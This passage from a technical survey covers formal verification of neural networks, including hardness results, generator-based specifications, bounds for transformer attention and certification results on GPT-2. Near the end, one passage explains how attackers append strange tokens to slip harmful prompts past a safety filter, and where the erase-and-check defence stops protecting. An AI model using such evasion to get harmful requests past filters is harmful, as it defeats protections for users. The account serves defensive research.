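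A verifier can prove local properties of image networks despite their many inputs, because it can split neurons when few of them are unstable. The difficulty comes from combining many inputs with a large region.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that cleverer splitting can solve the problem in general. A network with $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden layers of at most $n$ neurons each has at most about $n^{hd}$ linear pieces, and a simple algorithm can list the pieces and solve a linear program on each. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that no algorithm does essentially better on every network if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis is the widely believed conjecture that solving Boolean formulas with three variables per clause takes exponential time in the worst case.

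Their proof translates a graph problem into a network with one hidden layer. Each node of the graph has one of $k$ colours, and the problem is to find $k$ nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. The network has one input per colour, and each node of that colour corresponds to a value of the input. Froese and colleagues choose these values so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. This means that $x_i + x_j$ identifies a pair, and a few neurons can test whether its two nodes are connected. The maximum output is $k + k(k-1)/2$ if such a group of nodes exists, and at least 1 lower if it does not. With three colours, the maximum is 6 if the group exists and at most 5 otherwise. Each extra colour adds only one input, so a verifier whose running time grew slowly enough with the number of inputs would solve the graph problem faster than the hypothesis allows. Approximating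 the maximum within any constant factor is also hard.

This is a worst-case result for specially built networks. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the formula allows about $10^{51}$ pieces, yet PyRAT proved property 1 on each network in a few seconds. The theorem also doesn't separate local queries from whole-domain ones, because multiplying the first layer's weights by a large number fits the same hard structure into a tiny box. If the hypothesis is true, the theorem does rule out a splitting strategy that avoids exponential growth with the number of inputs on every network. Trained networks may be much easier, but so far general verifiers have shown this over whole domains only for networks with a handful of inputs.

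### Most whole-domain properties have no formula

In a local query, someone has already labelled the image "pedestrian", and the verifier only has to prove that the network's answer stays the same for nearby images. The matching whole-domain property is that the network recognises every pedestrian. Stating it requires a formula that picks out, from all possible pixel settings, those that show a pedestrian. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, argue that writing such a specification by hand is no easier than programming a solution to the original task. Language models have the same problem, because there is no known formula for "never deceives the user" over tokens, the short pieces of text that these models read and write.

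Controllers often avoid this problem because their inputs have a physical meaning. The designers of the ACAS Xu properties could write "the intruder is straight ahead" as limits on a distance and some angles. But even with five inputs, many useful regions have no simple description. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) shows that the inputs belonging to the advisory "weak left" form an irregular shape that would be impractical to define by hand.

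A second network can sometimes supply the missing definition. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) wanted to prove that a controller keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway. The controller takes an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image from a camera on the wing, so a direct proof would need a definition of which images look like a runway. They instead trained a generator, a network that produces images, on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. It has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that account for other variation, such as how much of a painted dash is visible.

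Connecting the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs instead of 128. This solves the specification problem and makes splitting feasible. The combined network made it possible to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre, provided the camera only delivers images the generator can produce. The LinearizeNN benchmark in VNN-COMP uses the same combined network.

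The proviso matters because a generator that produces too little variety makes the proof easier but less useful. One of the generators in the study showed signs of this, so Katz, Corso and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could produce for the same aircraft position. This check is sensible but limited, because all the training images came from one simulator and a 200-metre stretch of one runway. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes this use of generators as the state of the art, but says there is no established way to model the range of images a system might receive in the real world.

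Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use a generator to describe changes such as snow, fog or a different contrast. For an image $x$, the set of altered images is

$$S(x) = \{\, G(x,\; \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x)) : \|z\| \le \delta \,\}.$$

$G$ is the generator, $z$ is a short list of numbers that controls the change, and $\delta$ limits its size. The networks $\mu$ and $\sigma$ set the typical change for this image and how much it varies. The verifier must prove that the classifier labels every image in $S(x)$ correctly. VNN-COMP's dist-shift benchmark applies this to slanted handwritten digits. The best tools proved 64 properties and found counterexamples to the other eight.

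Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such a guarantee is only as good as the generator. They cite a theorem that a well-trained generator comes close to most real changes of the intended kind, but it can miss rare ones. A counterexample may also come from a fault in the generator rather than the classifier, so a person has to inspect it. The set $S(x)$ still starts from one labelled image, so these queries cover a more realistic set than a box around the image, but not the whole domain.

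In the cGAN benchmark, the property also depends on a second network, which estimates the distance shown in each generated image. A violation could come from an error in either network, and a proof shows only that the two agree, possibly on the wrong distance.

Geng and colleagues propose a specification that needs no generator. It uses an activation pattern, which lists the neurons that were on and those that were off for at least 99% of the training images of the digit 1. Marabou proved that the network assigns class 1 to every input that follows the pattern, however far it is from any example. Of the 1,135 test images of the digit, 959 (84%) follow the pattern. The proof covers a large part of the 784-dimensional input space, and it was probably feasible because the pattern fixes the state of many neurons, leaving the verifier fewer to split.

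However, the network being verified also defines the region. The proof shows that the network assigns class 1 to inputs that produce a certain internal state, but not that these inputs look like a 1. No test image of another digit followed this pattern, but across the patterns for all ten digits, 24 test images followed a pattern for the wrong digit, some perhaps because their labels are doubtful. A looser pattern, listing only neurons that behaved the same way on every training image of a 1, covers 99% of the test images, but Marabou found counterexamples that follow it.

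### Many whole-domain properties are false

A property that holds over a region also holds over every smaller region inside it, so enlarging the region can make a true property false but cannot do the opposite. Suppose each small part of a domain satisfies some property with probability 99%, independently of the others. The chance that 1,000 such parts all satisfy it is about 0.004%.

The competition results fit this. ACAS Xu property 7 was false, as were all 50 monotonicity properties and half of the cersyve properties. The simplest form of global robustness is also false for every useful classifier. In the safeNLP benchmark, networks classify sentences that another model has turned into lists of 30 numbers. Of its 1,080 properties, 662 were false, even though each covers only a box around reworded versions of one sentence and the networks had adversarial training on these boxes. Some of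 these violations may be harmless, because a box can contain points that match no real sentence.

These rates partly reflect how designers choose their queries, and they do not mean that every whole-domain property must be false. Developers can use a counterexample to retrain the network, or to narrow a property that was too broad, as ACAS Xu property 3 may have been. Either change creates a new query, and the correct answer to the original query is still "violated".

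Local properties are often false too. Ladner and colleagues' results for one CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255 imply that it misclassifies about 63% of the test images, either as they are or after a permitted change. Researchers can still report a certified accuracy of 35.5%, because each image has its own query and the failures only lower the percentage. A whole-domain property has a single verdict, and one bad input makes it false. This difference in counting explains part of the apparent success of local verification.

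### Local proofs do not add up

Suppose a verifier certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at radius 1/255. Each region is a box at most 2/255 wide in each of 3,072 directions, so together the regions fill at most

$$10^4 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{255}\right)^{3072} \approx 10^{-6464}$$

of the input space. At radius 8/255 the share is still only about $10^{-3690}$. Certifying more images would make no visible difference to these numbers.

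Almost all of the input space is meaningless noise where nobody needs a guarantee, but the certified regions also miss nearly all real images that are not at their centres. Geng and colleagues measured the maximum-norm distance between MNIST images of the same digit. For every digit, even the closest pair was much farther apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 VNN-COMP benchmarks. Neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images. The distances are large because moving a pen stroke by one pixel turns some black pixels white, and one such pixel is enough to put two images far apart in the maximum norm.

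A better defence of local proofs is statistical. If the test images are a random sample, the share that a verifier certifies is an estimate of the share it would certify among new images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, puts a limit on the error. If $\hat p$ is the certified share of $n$ independent images, then with 95% confidence the true share is at least

$$\hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

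With 10,000 images, the second term is 1.2 percentage points. The best CIFAR-10 network in the competition's certified-training benchmark had a certified accuracy of 66.0% at radius 2/255. We can therefore be 95% confident that the network correctly classifies at least 64.8% of new images from the same source, however someone changes them within that radius.

This guarantee covers the worst case over small changes to an image, but only the average over images. It requires that the test images be drawn independently from the same source as the new ones, and that developers did not use the test images to choose the network, although they often do use them this way. It does not apply to images from a different camera or images an attacker selects. It also does not identify which new images are safe, so a user who needs to know has to run the verifier on each one.

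Sampling also cannot show that a property always holds, only that it nearly always does. If all 10,000 sampled images passed, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of new images would fail. A system that handles a million images a day could still fail on up to 300 of them.

### What better algorithms could change

Unstable neurons and the work of splitting are computational problems, and better algorithms have already helped a great deal, as with the ACAS Xu networks. Tighter bounds can prove more neurons stable, and better splitting can finish the search sooner. But no algorithm can stabilise a neuron that switches within the region, and if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, the work for some networks will always grow exponentially with the number of inputs. How far trained networks are from that worst case is unknown, so it is reasonable to expect whole-domain proofs for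 controllers with somewhat more inputs than today's.

The lack of a formula is a specification problem. Even a verifier that solved every query instantly could not prove that a network recognises pedestrians until someone had defined which images contain them. Progress on this problem depends on better generators, better ways to check what they leave out, and designs in which the network's inputs have a clear meaning.

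If a network violates a property, a faster verifier finds the counterexample sooner, which helps developers repair the network. A proof is possible only if the network or the property changes.

Local proofs don't cover the whole domain partly because computation is limited, and better verifiers can certify larger regions around each image. But a region cannot extend past the point where the right answer changes. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the box of radius 0.5 around any image contains the grey image whose pixels are all 0.5. A classifier gives that grey image only one label, so it cannot be robust at that radius on images of two different classes, and no verifier could prove that it is.

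## Transformers and language models

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and so are many recent image classifiers. A transformer treats its input as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text or patches of an image, and stores a list of numbers, or vector, for each one. It has linear layers and activation functions like the networks discussed so far, but it also has attention, which makes each token's vector depend on the others and is much harder to bound.

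### What attention adds to the bounding problem

An attention layer multiplies the vector of each token $i$ by three fixed matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then computes

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{a_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j p_{ij} v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of each query. The score $a_{ij}$ measures how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output $o_i$ is the weighted average of the values.

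A linear layer multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights, but attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights $p_{ij}$ by values. All four depend on the input, so the verifier must bound products of two uncertain numbers.

Suppose $x$ lies between 1 and 3, and $y$ between 2 and 4. Neither $x - 1$ nor $y - 2$ can be negative, so their product cannot be negative either:

$$(x-1)(y-2) \ge 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad xy \ge 2x + y - 2.$$

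In the same way, $(x-1)(4-y) \ge 0$ gives $xy \le 4x + y - 4$. If $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, the two bounds are

$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y.$$

At the centre of the box the product is 6, and the bounds are 5 and 7. The lower bound is exact wherever $x = 1$ or $y = 2$. It is loosest at the corner $(3,4)$, where the bound is 8 and the product is 12. This largest error, 4, is the product of the two interval widths, so halving both widths cuts it to a quarter.

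These bounds are useful because they are linear, so back-substitution can cancel terms. Let $x$ be a query with a single entry, let $y$ be the key of one token, and let another token have a fixed key of 1.5. Leaving out the scaling, the scores are $xy$ and $1.5x$. Intervals put them between 2 and 12 and between 1.5 and 4.5, which overlap. The linear bound gives

$$xy - 1.5x \;\ge\; 0.5x + y - 2 \;\ge\; 0.5,$$

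so the token with key $y$ always gets more attention.

The upper limits of $x$ and $y$ give another valid lower bound, $xy \ge 4x + 3y - 12$, but it only shows that the difference is at least $-3.5$. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also valid, so a verifier can adjust the weighting as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026) proposes two families of adjustable bounds for the products in attention.

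Shi, Zhang and colleagues used fixed linear bounds of this kind in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) to verify networks with attention for the first time. They tested small sentiment classifiers and bounded how far the vectors of one or two words could move without changing the predicted class. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues introduced DeepT, a verifier that uses zonotopes with special rules for products and softmax, in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021). DeepT certified radii that were on average 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. It was also the first to certify transformers on long sentences in which an attacker may replace every word with a synonym.

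### Softmax and layer normalisation

Suppose two tokens have values of 10 and 12, and each has a score between 0 and 1. Each softmax weight then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The output is a weighted average of the two values, and its exact range is 10.5 to 11.5. But a verifier that bounds the weights separately allows both to be 0.27 or both to be 0.73, so it computes a range of 5.9 to 16.1.

To avoid this, the verifier has to use the fact that the weights add up to 1. If the values are fixed, it can compute the exact range of the output. The output is largest when the tokens with the highest values have their highest possible scores and all others have their lowest. The verifier only has to check each possible cutoff between the two groups, so $n$ tokens require at most $n + 1$ cases instead of $2^n$.

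Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which rescales each vector using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its own entries:

$$z_k = \frac{x_k - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound a fraction whose numerator and denominator are uncertain. If the numerator lies between 1 and 2 and $\sigma$ between 0.1 and 1, the fraction can be anything from 1 to 20. As the lower bound on $\sigma$ approaches zero, the upper bound on the fraction grows without limit.

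The entries of $z$ have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, so none of the $n$ entries can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$ in absolute value. The verifier can fall back on this fixed limit, which is 27.7 for a vector of 768 entries. It stops the bounds from growing from layer to layer, but it is very loose, since a typical entry has a size of about 1.

### Vision transformers in the competition

The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have two or three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. They use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. Batch normalisation takes its mean and standard deviation from the training data and keeps them fixed after training, so a verifier can treat it as a linear operation. Each of the 200 queries allows every pixel value of a small colour image to change by up to 1/255.

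Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 125 of these properties in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues report 123 in 2026. The difference could come from queries that finish close to the time limit. No tool has a higher undisputed count; ACT's 200 claimed proofs remain in doubt.

By comparison, α,β-CROWN solved 89% of the queries on the TinyImageNet residual network, which has about 50 times as many parameters. The two benchmarks select their images differently, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, attention seems to make a network harder to verify than its size would suggest. The vision transformers also lack layer normalisation, which language models usually have.

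### Representing changes to a text

Unlike an image, a text cannot change gradually, because there is no word halfway between "film" and "movie". Language models replace each token with a vector, called its embedding, so verifiers use regions in the space of these vectors.

A verifier can allow each number in the embeddings to change by a small amount, or it can cover the embeddings of a word and its synonyms with the smallest convex set that contains them all. A ten-word sentence with five choices for each word has about 9.8 million versions, and ten such sets, one for each word, cover them all, so the verifier doesn't have to list them. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) encloses perturbed embeddings in zonotopes as part of a framework for certifying the fairness of text models.

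These regions also contain mixtures of words that no text can produce. If the network is wrong only on such a mixture, the proof fails even though no user will ever see the error. The regions keep the number of tokens fixed, so they cover substituted words but not inserted or deleted ones.

Networks without attention can be easier to verify on long texts. LSTM and GRU networks read one token at a time and update a state of fixed size. If every permitted token maps every state in a box to a state in the same box, that box bounds the state for texts of any length. Forward invariance for controllers uses the same argument. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) uses such boxes to certify film review classifiers against an attacker who may substitute synonyms anywhere in the text. The certificates also held in a second computation that protected against rounding errors.

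### safeNLP and the embedding gap

The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP covers classifiers for questions that a chatbot should recognise, such as whether the user is asking if it is a robot. The approach comes from Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, and works as follows:

1. Take a sentence, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. Produce variants of it with typing errors, changed words or different phrasing.
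3. Use Sentence-BERT, a transformer that turns sentences into vectors, to encode the original and all the variants. Reduce each vector to 30 numbers.
4. Find a box that contains all of these points.
5. Prove that a small classifier with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters gives the same class everywhere in the box.

The last step is well within reach of current verifiers. In 2026 they settled all 1,080 queries and proved 418 of them.

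The proof covers only the small classifier. Sentence-BERT has millions of parameters, and no verifier has bounded how its output changes when a user rewords a sentence. The designers instead ran it on the variants they produced.

The box also only approximates the set of sentences with the same meaning. Suppose the encoder produced only two numbers and placed the original sentence at $(0,0)$ and two variants at $(0.2, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.3)$. The smallest box around them has a corner at $(0.2, 0.3)$, where there may be no sentence. The encoder might also place another phrasing of the same question at $(0.25, 0.1)$, just outside the box, where the proof would not apply.

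A 30-dimensional box has about a billion corners, so even thousands of variants leave nearly all of it empty. The box may also contain a sentence with a different meaning, in which case a successful proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies that sentence.

Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between the region and the meaning, and propose ways to measure it. A larger box covers more rewordings, but it is more likely to contain unrelated sentences and is harder to verify. Better bounds would help only with the difficulty of verification.

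### Results for GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies verification methods to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters. The paper examines whether the model's most likely next token stays the same when the embeddings change slightly. Each input had eight tokens with 768 numbers each, or 6,144 numbers in total, and each number could change by up to 0.002.

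For 45 of 50 inputs, the method certified that the predicted token stayed ahead of the other tokens in the original top 20. When it also had to rule out the remaining 50,237 tokens in the vocabulary, it succeeded for only 20 inputs.

The method uses a kind of zonotope that can store products of noise symbols. For example, if $x = 1 + \epsilon$ and $y = 1 - \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ between $-1$ and $1$, their product is $1 - \epsilon^2$, which is at most 1. The linear upper bound from the general formula above is $2x$, which can be as high as 4. Keeping the $\epsilon^2$ term avoids this error when queries and keys depend on the same inputs.

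To get past the first layer, Zhang and colleagues replace all the earlier layers with a linear approximation around the original input, plus an error term. They estimate this error from samples instead of computing a strict bound, and for the next-token results they double the estimate for safety. Even the doubled estimate can be too low. For example, if we approximate $x^2$ near $x = 1$ by $2x - 1$, the error is $(x-1)^2$, which reaches 0.01 at a distance of 0.1. Samples that go only half as far would show an error of at most 0.0025, and doubling that gives 0.005.

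On a small four-layer test transformer, the strict bound was at least 75 times the sampled estimate. Using the strict bound for GPT-2 would probably have left few certificates, if any. Attacks on 450 combinations of inputs and radii found no errors in the certificates. The next-token results are therefore good evidence of stability, but not proofs.

The region is also too small to contain any real text other than the original, because a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the change needed to reach the nearest other token.

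Zhang and colleagues also asked the simpler question of whether the token that receives the most attention in a given layer stays the same. The table gives the share of cases that each method certified. The limit in the last column comes from attacks and sampling.

| Model and layer | Radius | Zhang and colleagues | CROWN | IBP | Attack limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 51.2% | 3.8% | 95.0% |
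| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 90.9% |

The first-layer result uses strict bounds, while the second-layer results rely on the sampled error. CROWN does worse than plain intervals on GPT-2 because its bounds on softmax become extremely loose. Each input took about 45 minutes on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters.

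Researchers often interpret a language model's internal states with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each state from a small number of features with readable labels. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bounded how far the rebuilt state can be from the real one. Retraining GPT-2's sparse autoencoder lowered this bound by about 90% at one layer. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to stay among the strongest when the wording changed.

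They verified each layer separately, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". For each layer, they built a region around the states that a sample of reworded sentences produced. The proof holds for every state in this region, but another rewording might produce a state outside it. They suggest closing this gap by proving that each block of the model maps its region into the next block's region. At one layer, their regions are about five times too small for this.

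They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases. The robustness property is false in these cases, but the change is not always a mistake, because the appropriate next word can depend on the wording.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) changes the architecture to suit the verifier. It replaces softmax with sparsemax, a similar but piecewise-linear function, and uses simpler normalisation. In small models trained on short sequences of symbols, a logic solver could exhaustively check the parts that close quotation marks and keep track of brackets. A model of GPT-2's size trained well with the same operations but was too large for the solver to verify directly.

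### Guarantees that do not need bounds

Running a language model can also prove properties of its outputs, without computing any bounds. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) starts from one prompt and follows only the most likely next tokens at each step. With three choices per step, ten steps give 59,049 continuations. The program can then check a statement about the probabilities of these continuations, for example that an unwanted word is unlikely to appear. The result does not cover other prompts, or continuations that contain less likely tokens.

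*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a guarantee for a filter that detects harmful prompts. Attackers can sometimes get past such a filter by appending strange tokens to a prompt. The method therefore runs the filter on the full prompt and again after erasing the last token, the last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20. If the filter flags any of these versions, the system rejects the prompt.

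If the filter recognises a harmful prompt on its own, an attacker cannot hide that prompt by appending up to 20 tokens, because one of the shortened versions is the prompt itself. This argument works for a filter of any size. But if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of versions grows very quickly. Erasing every possible set of five tokens from a 100-token prompt gives about 75 million versions. The guarantee also doesn't cover harmful prompts that the filter fails to recognise on their own.

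### The distance to deployed language models

Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small. It accepts 128,000 tokens, roughly 16,000 times as many as in the inputs that Zhang and colleagues used.

Memory would be a problem long before a verifier reached this scale. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that standard bound propagation has to keep its weights and coefficients on a single GPU. They adapt two methods for training large models to spread this data over several GPUs. This helps, but the number of coefficients can grow with the square of the input length. With only 768 numbers per token, an input of 128,000 tokens contains about 98 million numbers. Linear bounds that connect every number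 in one layer to every input number would need about $10^{16}$ coefficients, or 39 petabytes in 32-bit format.

Whole-domain properties are even harder to verify, quite apart from the problem that nobody has a formula for most of the behaviour people care about. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $4 \times 10^{37}$ possible eight-token inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try them all. A verifier that uses the weights could in principle avoid this, but only if it can bound the model's outputs over large sets of texts at once.

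Building a Lipschitz limit into an image classifier makes some whole-domain proofs possible, but the same approach may not suit language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that some tasks require attention to switch sharply from one token to another, which such a limit would prevent. The limit would also apply to how the output changes with distance between embeddings, whereas users care about differences between texts. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a useful model has to respond to that change.
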